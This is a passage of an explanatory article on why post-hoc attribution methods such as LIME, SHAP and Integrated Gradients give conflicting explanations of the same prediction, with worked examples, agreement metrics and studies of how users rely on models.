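# Conflicting explanations of black-box models and their effect on user reliance

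## Post-hoc explanations and the people who use them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model made a prediction, produced by a separate procedure after the model has been trained. Banks, insurers and content moderators use these explanations because many of their models are black boxes, which means users can see the inputs and outputs but cannot inspect or follow the steps in between. Researchers have devised dozens of explanation procedures, and two of them may produce opposite explanations for the same prediction.

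*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a loan denial with two conflicting explanations, reported by one of the 25 data scientists interviewed. One explanation showed bankruptcy as a top feature counting towards the denial, while the other showed it counting against the denial. The data scientist was willing to trust the prediction based on the first explanation but not the second. A loan officer shown the same two explanations would be in a worse position, because the officer did not build the model and cannot test it further, but still has to confirm or overturn the denial.

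Both charts are feature attributions, which are post-hoc explanations that give each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. A feature is one item of the input, such as income. The method measures each contribution against a baseline, which is a reference input or a distribution of inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices: an input of all zeros, the population average, a sample from the training data, or a reference that suits the kind of data, such as a blurred copy of an image.

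Two correctly calculated explanations can give the same feature contributions of opposite sign if they use different baselines. Suppose a model's refusal score falls by 0.01 for every £1,000 of income, and an applicant earns £40,000. If the baseline is no income, the applicant's income contributes −0.4 to the score and counts against refusal. If the baseline is the average applicant, who earns £50,000, it contributes +0.1 and counts towards refusal.

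### Methods that perturb the input

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs nothing from the model except its predictions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start by rewriting the case as a list of components that are either present or absent: words in a text, patches in an image. They then make many altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of the components switched off, and run the model on every copy. Copies close to the original get a large weight and distant ones a small weight. Finally they fit a simple linear model $g$ to the results, choosing it to minimise

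$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the black-box model, $z$ is an altered copy of the original case $x$, and $z'$ lists which components are present or absent in that copy. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ decreases as the copy gets further from $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complexity, in practice a cap on the number of components in the explanation. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. They show which components push the output up or down near this case, assuming a linear approximation is good enough there. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

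Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the gains of a joint venture among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to predictions under the name SHAP. The features are the players and the prediction is the gain. The calculation begins from the model's average output, before any feature of the case is known. It then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change in expected output at the moment it comes in. Since the credit usually depends on the order, the calculation goes through every possible order and averages:

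$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

In this formula, $F$ is the set of all features, $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before feature $i$. The formula is meant to split the gap between this prediction and the average prediction fairly among the features.

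*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the averaging with a toy model whose output is the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs have a baseline of 0, and their values in the case being explained are 1 and 3. Revealing the first input leaves the output at 0, and revealing the second then raises it to 1, so the second gets all the credit. In the reverse order the first gets all the credit, so on average each input gets half.

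With $M$ features there are $2^M$ subsets to evaluate, more than a million for 20 features. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced to cut this cost, replaces the full sum with a weighted linear regression of the kind LIME uses. The difference lies in the weights. LIME's creators chose theirs by judgement, as a function of distance, whereas the KernelSHAP weight for a subset of size $|S|$,

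$$\pi(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)},$$

is the one that makes the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values. It is largest for subsets that contain almost none of the features or almost all of them. In practice the method also needs values for the features it leaves out, and the usual shortcut is to draw them as though features were independent of one another, which income and credit score, for instance, plainly are not.

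Lundberg and Lee also prove a uniqueness result that has added much to SHAP's reputation. Only one additive attribution satisfies three conditions together: the contributions sum to the prediction, absent features get zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. However, the proof assumes a particular way of treating absent features, so it cannot show which treatment to use.

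### Methods that use the gradient

A second family of explanation methods uses the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as each feature changes. These methods need access to the model's internals and a smooth enough model, which in practice means a neural network. A decision tree has no useful gradient because its output changes in steps.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the plain gradient to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score for a class:

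$$w_i=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel. The largest gradients, positive or negative, mark the pixels where a tiny change would move the score most. Gradients therefore measure sensitivity, and a feature can matter a great deal without the output being sensitive to it. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, though the feature is responsible for the whole output.

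Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the feature's own value:

$$a_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model, where the score is a sum of weights times values. Because it uses zero as the baseline, it gives odd results when a value of zero is informative. For example, if black pixels have the value 0, a black ball on a white background can never show up in the explanation, even if the network recognises it correctly.

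SmoothGrad deals with a different weakness. Gradient maps of images tend to look speckled, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient itself fluctuates from point to point. They followed one pixel's gradient along a path between two images that a person could not tell apart, and found that it changed significantly on the way, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image $n$ times and average the gradients:

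$$\hat w_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i},\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The result is the average sensitivity over near-copies of the case. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged this by eye because there was no correct map to compare with, and a map that looks cleaner may not be more accurate.

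Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, gets round the flat-region problem by collecting gradients all the way along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the case $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The contributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference between the output for the case and the output for the baseline. Shapley values also divide a difference among the inputs, but the two methods can divide it differently. In the toy model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, the first input is the smaller one all along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit, whereas Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. Other researchers have since found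 counterexamples to their original claims that the method is unique. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) establishes uniqueness under four different sets of axioms, within a restricted class of methods.

### Debugging and decision support

Data scientists use attributions mainly to debug a model or to decide whether it is fit to deploy. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94 per cent of held-out posts correctly, but LIME attributed its prediction for one post to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the data, and the remedy was to fix the data and train again.

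In decision support, the reader of an explanation must accept or reject a single prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a hypothetical doctor who sees that a model predicts flu. The explanation counts sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor weighs this against medical knowledge. If a second method counts the absence of fatigue as evidence for flu, a data scientist can investigate the disagreement, but the doctor cannot retrain the model and must still treat the patient.

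For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations and found that debugging was by far the most common use of explanations. Engineers and data scientists read most of the explanations, followed by domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. One organisation supplied Shapley values for credit-risk models. Risk analysts reviewed them before launch to check that a model used the features a person would use, and decision makers could consult them afterwards. The same organisation had found that LIME's output conflicted with human intuition, which makes it an early example of a firm choosing between conflicting methods by preferring the one that looked right.

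More recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Three quarters of the firms used AI, and 81 per cent of those used some explainability method. Feature importance (72 per cent) and SHAP (64 per cent) were the most popular, and over half the firms used three or more methods. According to Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), the next survey was open to firms until 31 July 2026, so these percentages may soon be out of date.

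Practitioners often use several explanation methods side by side. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) draws on interviews with 15 experts, of whom eight had used SHAP-based methods and seven LIME. Some added further methods to compare the explanations, and only four found that their methods met their goals. Practitioners also increasingly tailor SHAP and LIME output to the features that matter most to their stakeholders, according to the review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026). Such tailoring could hide a conflict between explanations from the person who has to decide.

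### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards the model, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the model's prediction in one's own decision. A person can have one without the other. For example, a loan officer may think poorly of a model but follow it anyway because overturning a refusal means an hour of paperwork. Older papers often use "trust" for both. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, distinguish trusting a model, meaning that one expects it to behave reasonably once deployed, from trusting a prediction enough to act on it, which is very nearly reliance.

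Overreliance is the share of a model's wrong predictions that the user follows, and underreliance is the share of its right predictions that the user rejects. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 loan applications, and an officer follows 72 of the right predictions and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Overreliance is then 60 per cent, underreliance is 10 per cent, and the officer gets 80 decisions right. If the officer becomes warier and follows only 56 of the right predictions and 6 of the wrong ones, overreliance halves to 30 per cent, but underreliance triples to 30 per cent and the officer gets only 70 decisions right.

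Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, classify "incompatible explanations" from different methods as one type of failure. They point to user studies in which the conflict confused people and lowered their trust, in some cases so much that they rejected the system. Whether lower trust is good or bad depends on which predictions people stop following. Conflicting explanations therefore raise two separate questions. The first is why methods that explain the same prediction of the same model conflict, and whether one of them is wrong when they do. The second is whether users who see the conflict follow fewer wrong predictions in particular or just fewer predictions overall.

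## What counts as disagreement, and how common it is

Two attributions of the same prediction almost never give the same numbers, so the amount of disagreement depends on which differences are counted. Krishna and colleagues therefore began with half-hour interviews asking 25 data scientists what they would call a disagreement. They found the interviewees through the explainable-machine-learning groups of three American technology and financial-services companies.

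Of the 25 data scientists, 21 (84 per cent) said that two explanations disagree if their top features differ. They typically look at only the five to ten largest contributions, so they usually miss a feature that drops off that list. Nineteen (76 per cent) mentioned differences in the sign of a contribution, as in the bankruptcy case, and 18 (72 per cent) mentioned differences in the order of the top features. Sixteen (64 per cent) also look at the relative order of particular features. One of them often checks whether salary matters more than credit score in loan approvals, and would see a disagreement if two explanations ranked them differently.

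All but one of the 25 (96 per cent) said that raw values from different methods are not directly comparable, because LIME's, for example, are regression coefficients, while SHAP's are shares of a prediction. A value of 0.4 for income from one method and 0.1 from the other may describe the same influence.

Of these 25 data scientists, 21 said they had often run into disagreement as they defined it. In a later online study by the same team, 14 of 19 people who used explanations at work said they saw disagreement there, and three of the other five had not really paid attention to the issue. Twelve people took part in both studies. Both samples consist of specialists who know several methods, whereas a loan officer whose software displays one SHAP chart would never notice a conflict.

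### Six metrics

Krishna and colleagues turned the answers into six scores, and on all of them a lower value means stronger disagreement. Four scores use only the top $k$ features of each explanation, ranked by the size of the contribution regardless of its sign. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the top-$k$ sets of explanations A and B, feature agreement is the share of features that appear in both:

$$\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{k}$$

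Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it also has the same rank $r$ in both explanations:

$$\frac{|\{f\in T_A\cap T_B : r_A(f)=r_B(f)\}|}{k}$$

Sign agreement has the same form but requires the same sign instead of the same rank, and signed rank agreement requires both.

The other two scores compare the order of a set of features that the user chooses, which may be all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient. For $n$ features without ties, with $d_f$ as the difference between a feature's two ranks, it is

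$$1-\frac{6\sum_f d_f^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation runs from 1, when two explanations rank the features in the same order, to −1, when the orders are exactly reversed. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision as follows:

| Feature | Explanation A | Rank in A | Explanation B | Rank in B |
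|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.40 | 1 | −0.25 | 2 |
| Debt | −0.30 | 2 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Age | +0.20 | 3 | +0.12 | 4 |
| Tenure | +0.10 | 4 | +0.15 | 3 |
| Region | +0.05 | 5 | +0.02 | 5 |

With $k=3$ for the top-feature scores and all five features for the other two, the results are:

| Metric | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | income and debt are in both top threes | 2/3 |
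| Rank agreement | neither has the same rank in both | 0 |
| Sign agreement | only debt has the same sign in both | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | no feature matches in rank and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 8 of 10 pairs are in the same order | 0.8 |

Krishna and colleagues treat a disagreement as non-trivial if rank correlation is below 0.5 or any of the other five scores is below 0.75. By that rule, explanations A and B disagree on four metrics and agree on two. The two metrics on which they agree don't take sign into account, so they don't reflect the difference that would trouble a loan officer most, which is that income counts in opposite directions in A and B.

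The zero for rank agreement is harsh, since income and debt only swap places. Krishna and colleagues also tried weighted rank agreement, a softer metric that gives a shared feature partial credit according to how far apart its two ranks are. A and B score 4/9 on it. Across their experiments, Krishna and colleagues found slightly less disagreement with softer metrics of this kind.

Two random rankings of $n$ features share $k/n$ of their top $k$ on average, and a given position holds the same feature in both with probability $1/n$. For five features and $k=3$, the expected feature agreement by chance is 0.6, so the 2/3 in the example is barely better than random. Two random rankings have an expected rank correlation of 0 and an expected pairwise rank agreement of 0.5, whatever the number of features.

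### Tables and images

In the version published in 2024, Krishna and colleagues applied the metrics to four datasets, six models and six explanation methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. For methods that rely on random samples, they drew enough that more would hardly have changed the explanation, so sampling noise can explain little of the disagreement.

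Two of the datasets are tables. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predict whether a commercial algorithm rated the defendant a low or a high risk of reoffending. German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, with $k=5$, the methods scored somewhat higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other four measures. But feature agreement is bound to be fairly high here, because two lists of five features drawn from seven must have at least three in common. The score cannot fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71. Rank correlation, which has no such minimum, was negative for several defendants in 14 of the 15 pairs of methods.

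The plain gradient consistently agreed well with SmoothGrad, as did gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but agreement across the two pairs was weak. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while the other two methods measure a contribution relative to a baseline. Sarpong and Commey argue that most of the disagreement researchers report is between methods that compute different quantities and so shouldn't be expected to agree.

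The scores also match people's judgments. In the online study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of charts for COMPAS predictions, choosing pairs that conflicted strongly. Participants said that 68 per cent of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. Everyone who saw the plain gradient beside SmoothGrad thought the two agreed at least to some extent, while everyone who saw the plain gradient beside Integrated Gradients thought the two disagreed.

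The choice of $k$ can change the result considerably. On COMPAS, rank agreement and signed rank agreement fell as $k$ rose. Features further down the list tend to have small contributions of similar size, so a slight difference between methods is probably enough to change their order. Feature agreement must reach 1 when $k$ includes every feature, because both lists then contain the same features.

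More features can mean more disagreement, but this too depends on the metric. Krishna and colleagues found lower rank agreement on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven. This held for both the neural network and logistic regression, whether they compared the top quarter of the features or all of them. They suggest this is because 20 features allow many more possible rankings than seven. When they added two larger datasets, the bigger of which had 128 features, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement did not change drastically, although LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest. These findings are compatible because an exact match of ranks becomes less likely by chance as features are added, while the chance levels of rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement stay the same.

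Model complexity had a similar but weaker effect. Disagreement was as strong or stronger for the neural network than for logistic regression on both tables. Krishna and colleagues think that a complex model is harder to approximate with a simple one, which leaves more room for the methods to err in different ways. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which both combine many decision trees, showed similar levels of disagreement to each other. Only LIME and KernelSHAP could explain these models, because they need no gradient.

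A recent credit model shows the same dependence on the metric. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a combination of five models on a public set of 32,581 loan applications and explained it with SHAP and LIME. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, a modest overlap given that two random top tens from the model's 17 inputs would share about six. LIME's most important feature ranked only eleventh for SHAP. The order of the shared features had a Kendall's tau of 0.43, on a scale from −1 to 1 like Spearman's coefficient. With so few features, a value that high could easily arise by chance ($p=0.18$). Pratama and Tseng ranked the features by their average importance, over 100 applications for SHAP and 50 for LIME, so their result concerns the model as a whole, and explanations of individual applications might agree more or less.

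*XALIGN* (2026) presents a visual tool for comparing explanations and includes case studies on German Credit and weather data. It compares LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of tree models to calculate SHAP values. The three methods sometimes disagree on whether a given range of a feature's values raises or lowers the model's prediction, even though KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP are both meant to estimate Shapley values.

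Krishna and colleagues found both their best and their worst agreement on images. They explained the predictions of ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. LIME and KernelSHAP used segments of the picture as features, such as an object or the background. The two methods had a rank correlation of 0.90, and their other five agreement scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.95. The gradient methods used single pixels as features, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, no better than random.

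Krishna and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that disagreement may depend on how finely one divides the image. That is plausible, because a photograph has few segments and many pixels, and neighbouring pixels can easily swap ranks. However, the comparison also used different methods for segments and pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which were used on segments, are both weighted regressions, so one would expect them to agree. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which were used on pixels, measure different things and might conflict on segments too.

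### Text and language models

Researchers had found disagreement between explanations of text models before Krishna and colleagues named the problem. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared five attribution methods: LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which passes contributions back through a network layer by layer) and two approximations of SHAP built on the last two. They used 500 test examples from each of five datasets. Two datasets contain film reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative. The other three contain pairs of sentences, for which the model decides, for example, whether one contradicts the other.

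For each example, Neely and colleagues ranked every word by importance and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is twice the pairwise rank agreement minus one, so explanations A and B above would score 0.6. They left out comparisons between a method and its own SHAP version, because the two are bound to be similar. The remaining pairs of methods averaged 0.27, so two methods put about 63 per cent of word pairs in the same order on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

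Agreement depended heavily on the model. It averaged 0.43 for an older recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions, but only 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer of the type behind today's language models. On one of the film-review datasets, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT correlated at 0.87 for the recurrent network and 0.05 for DistilBERT. A practitioner who tested the two methods only on the recurrent network could wrongly conclude that they were interchangeable for the transformer too. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) also reports lower agreement for transformers, and low correlation between methods generally.

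In 2019 Jain and Wallace questioned whether attention weights, the numbers a network uses to set each word's influence on the result, explain its predictions. Part of their evidence was that the weights correlated poorly with established attribution methods. Other researchers then cited better correlation as evidence that they had improved attention-based explanations. This kind of test became popular, but Neely and colleagues object that the established methods do not agree with one another either, so none of them can serve as the standard.

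They also doubt that each prediction has a single right ranking. If two words together signal that one sentence contradicts another, there may be no answer to which matters more, and several rankings could be equally faithful to what the model computes. Low correlation would then make good methods look bad. This is a strong objection to comparing rankings of every word, where the order of the least important words counts as much as the order of the most important. It is weaker when two methods disagree about the top word or about whether a word counts for or against the prediction.

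For text, Krishna and colleagues used AG News, a dataset of sentences from news articles, which a recurrent network sorted into four topics. They set $k$ at 11, about a quarter of the words in an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so typically no more than one of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. Random rankings of a sentence that long would score about 0.02, so the methods are related, but a user who compared two lists would find almost no words at the same rank. Feature agreement was higher, reaching 0.61 between the plain gradient and gradient times input. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods averaged 0.27, and KernelSHAP's averaged 0.11.

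For text, as for tables, measured agreement depends on how many top features are compared. *PLEX* (2025) introduces an explanation method for classifiers based on large language models and compares it with LIME on detecting emotions in sentences. The two methods chose the same top word nearly 80 per cent of the time. Their overlap fell to 55 per cent for the top two words and about 50 per cent for the top three, then rose steadily as the lists grew longer. Some of that rise is automatic, because longer lists from the same sentence are bound to share more words. Agreement on the top word is better evidence that the methods have found the same thing, at least for emotions, which a single word often indicates.

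The results for medical text are less favourable. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) used a transformer to sort summaries of medical papers into five categories of disease, without first training it on such summaries. They took the top 20 words from each of five explanation methods and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words that two lists share by the number of different words across both. Explanations A and B above would score 2/4 for their top threes. The average was 0.27, or about eight or nine shared words out of 20.

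All five methods picked out "metastatic" in a summary about a melanoma, and the average overlap between methods was 0.33. In a summary from the general category, no word appeared on all five lists, the average overlap fell to 0.17, and LIME's overlap with one other method was 0.036. The model classified 86 per cent of cancer summaries correctly but only 6 per cent of general ones, so Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues propose that disagreement could warn of an unreliable prediction. Their evidence is thin because they compared the methods on only five summaries, one per category, all of which the model had classified correctly and which they had chosen for their clear medical vocabulary. Testing the idea would require many correct and incorrect predictions from the same category.

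They also report that similar methods agree more, but the differences are small. SHAP and LIME averaged 0.31. Gradient times input and occlusion, which hides one word at a time and records the change in the output, work quite differently but still averaged 0.29. The pattern is clearer for methods that trace a language model's output to examples in its training data instead of words in its input. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 of these methods and finds high agreement within each family, but concludes that methods from different families are not reliable substitutes.

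When a language model explains its own answer, the choice of attribution method can determine how faithful that explanation appears. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) tested whether two Llama 3 models base their explanations on the same words of a question as their answers. They calculated one attribution for the answer and one for the explanation, then correlated the two. On a set of common-sense questions, the larger model's average correlation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a variant of Integrated Gradients.

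LIME and the variant of Integrated Gradients agreed on which explanations were best only about as often as random choice would. Admoni and colleagues had the model write five explanations for each question and used each method to rank them by how well they matched the answer. On 10,880 questions, the two methods chose the same best explanation about a fifth of the time and shared about 60% of their top three. Training the models to write explanations that scored better on one method also improved that method's scores on new subjects, but it did not improve scores on the other method.

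A language model can also produce the attribution itself. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tests three models that judge whether two database records describe the same thing, then explain the judgement both by scoring the importance of each part of the records and by giving a change that would reverse the answer. If both explanations are accurate, the changes should mostly affect the parts with the highest scores. They seldom did for ChatGPT-5 and even less often for Llama-3.1, but did more often for Claude-4.6.

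## Why explanations of the same prediction differ

Explanations of one prediction by one model can differ even if every calculation is correct. The methods may measure different quantities, divide the effect of interacting features differently, or make different assumptions about correlated features. Their results may also depend on random sampling and data preparation. Explanations of two models can differ for those reasons and because the models can make the same prediction from different features.

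### Different quantities

Suppose a model scores a machine's risk of failure as

$$f(a,b)=3a+b^2$$

where $a$ is the machine's age in decades and $b$ is how far its temperature is above normal, in tens of degrees. A ten-year-old machine running 16 degrees too hot has $a=1$ and $b=1.6$, so its score is 5.56. Common methods explain that score as follows:

| Method | Age ($a$) | Temperature ($b$) | Top feature |
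|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 3.2 | temperature |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 5.12 | temperature |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 2.56 | age |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, −2) | 3 | −1.44 | age |

The gradient ranks temperature first because the score is slightly more sensitive to a small change in $b$ than in $a$. Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0) compare the machine with a new one at normal temperature. They rank age first because the machine's age adds 3 to the score and its extra heat adds only 2.56. A baseline of (0, −2) represents a new machine running 20 degrees too cold, which adds 4 to that machine's score. Running 16 degrees too hot adds 1.44 less than that, so the Shapley value for temperature changes from 2.56 to −1.44.

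Because this model adds up one term per feature, Integrated Gradients gives the same results as Shapley values for either baseline. Such sign changes also happen with real models. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues showing that Integrated Gradients can give most features opposite signs with a zero baseline and an average baseline. They count this as a failure of the method only if the researcher hides the baseline or presents the result as the only possible one.

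### Interactions

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the model

$$f(a,b,c)=ab+0.8c$$

$a$ and $b$ might stand for fuel and a spark, which are dangerous only together. The case to explain is (1, 1, 1), for which the model outputs 1.8, and the baseline is zero for every feature.

| Calculation | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature at a time from the case | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
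| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Add one feature at a time to the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Removing either $a$ or $b$ reduces the product to zero, so each gets full credit for it and $c$ ranks last. Shapley values split that credit equally between $a$ and $b$, which moves $c$ to first place. Adding $a$ or $b$ alone to the baseline doesn't change the output, so neither gets any credit. Only the Shapley values add up to the output of 1.8, but a safety engineer who wants to know what would happen without the spark needs the removal scores in the top row.

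Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, show that several popular methods differ in exactly this way. They write the model as a sum of terms,

$$f(x)=\sum_{u\subseteq F} f_u(x_u)$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and each term $f_u$ depends only on the features in the subset $u$. A term with two or more features is an interaction. They then express three methods in these terms. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output as one feature varies, and it contains only that feature's own term, apart from a constant. SHAP adds an equal share of every interaction in which the feature takes part. Permutation importance replaces the feature's value with values from other cases and, in the version they use, counts every such interaction in full.

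If the three methods draw replacement values from the same data, they give the same contributions for a model without interactions, so any disagreement between them proves that the model has interactions. This doesn't extend to gradients, because the gradient and the Shapley values rank the machine model's features differently even though that model has no interactions.

### Correlated features

To calculate the expected output when only some features are known, a method has to fill in the others. The marginal approach draws the missing values from the whole dataset, whatever the known features are. The conditional approach draws them only from cases that match the known features. For a set $S$ of known features, the expected outputs are

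$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

where $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the features outside $S$.

Suppose a credit model's output equals the applicant's income and ignores the credit score. Both features have an average of 0, and in this data they are always equal. For an applicant with a value of 1 on both, marginal Shapley values give income 1 and credit score 0. Conditional Shapley values give each feature 0.5, because knowing either one raises the expected output to 1. A weaker correlation narrows the gap between the two methods. If the features followed a normal distribution with equal variances and a correlation of 0.6, the conditional method would give the credit score 0.3.

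The marginal result describes the model's formula, and the conditional result describes how much each feature reveals about the output. Chen and colleagues (2020) describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses postcode would choose the marginal result, but one who suspects that other features stand in for postcode would learn more from the conditional result.

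Each approach has a weakness. The marginal approach creates combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a very high income with a very poor credit score, and the model's output for them may mean little. Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated on real cases but not on artificial ones, so LIME and SHAP did not reveal the discrimination. The conditional approach requires estimating how all the features depend on one another, which is hard when there are many. For tree models of tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend using marginal SHAP by default and discussing the conditional version when the correlation between features is meaningful, for instance because one column is a function of another. They also note that a "Shapley value" is not fully defined until the researcher states which approach it uses.

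### Sampling noise and data preparation

LIME and KernelSHAP both use random samples, so the contributions they calculate can differ slightly from run to run. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured this noise and the effect of a routine choice in data preparation, whether to record age in years or in bands. Hwang and colleagues had already found that such choices can change SHAP's results enough to make a discriminatory model look neutral, and Patel wanted to know whether LIME is equally sensitive.

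Patel trained a random forest on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then kept the model fixed. Before passing each case to the model, Patel replaced the person's age with the midpoint of an age band. Patel tried three, five and ten bands, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people. With three bands of equal width, every age below about 41 was replaced with 29.2. Patel explained the predictions for 120 people several times with different random samples, and used the variation between runs on the original data as the noise level.

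KernelSHAP's contribution for age changed by more than the noise level in all six versions, with median ratios from 2.4 to 59. LIME's did so in only two, and its results were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run. In the other four versions, a LIME user could not have told the effect of the age bands from the effect of running LIME again. LIME may be just as sensitive to data preparation as KernelSHAP, because greater noise can hide a real change. The two methods also had different computing budgets.

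When age was grouped into bands, between 45 and 94 per cent of people, depending on the version, had an unusually large change in KernelSHAP's contribution for age, although their predicted class stayed the same. But the order of the features barely changed. The median rank correlation between the original and banded explanations was above 0.979, and the top three features typically stayed the same. Age bands caused very little disagreement by the criteria data scientists use. The study covers one model and one banded feature, so changing several features at once might have a larger effect.

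Patel also proves that, for KernelSHAP, putting ages into bands before they reach the model is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model for a person of the banded age, compared with other people of banded ages. This is because KernelSHAP builds its artificial cases by combining features of the person with features of others, and banding the ages before or after that step gives the same result. A 40-year-old in the lowest of three equal bands thus gets the explanation for someone aged 29.2, so part of the change in the explanation comes from the changed ages rather than from instability. The equivalence does not hold for LIME because it still varies age in years.

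### A common framework for the methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight attribution methods as versions of one procedure. Each method fits a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, to the black-box model $f$ around the case $x$:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim Z}\bigl[\ell(f,g,x,\xi)\bigr]$$

$G$ is the class of simple models, $\xi$ is a random change to the case, $Z$ is the distribution of those changes (the neighbourhood), and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ fits. Some methods fit the outputs of $f$ and others fit its gradients. For six of the eight, the framework gives the following contributions for temperature in the machine example, with zero as the baseline:

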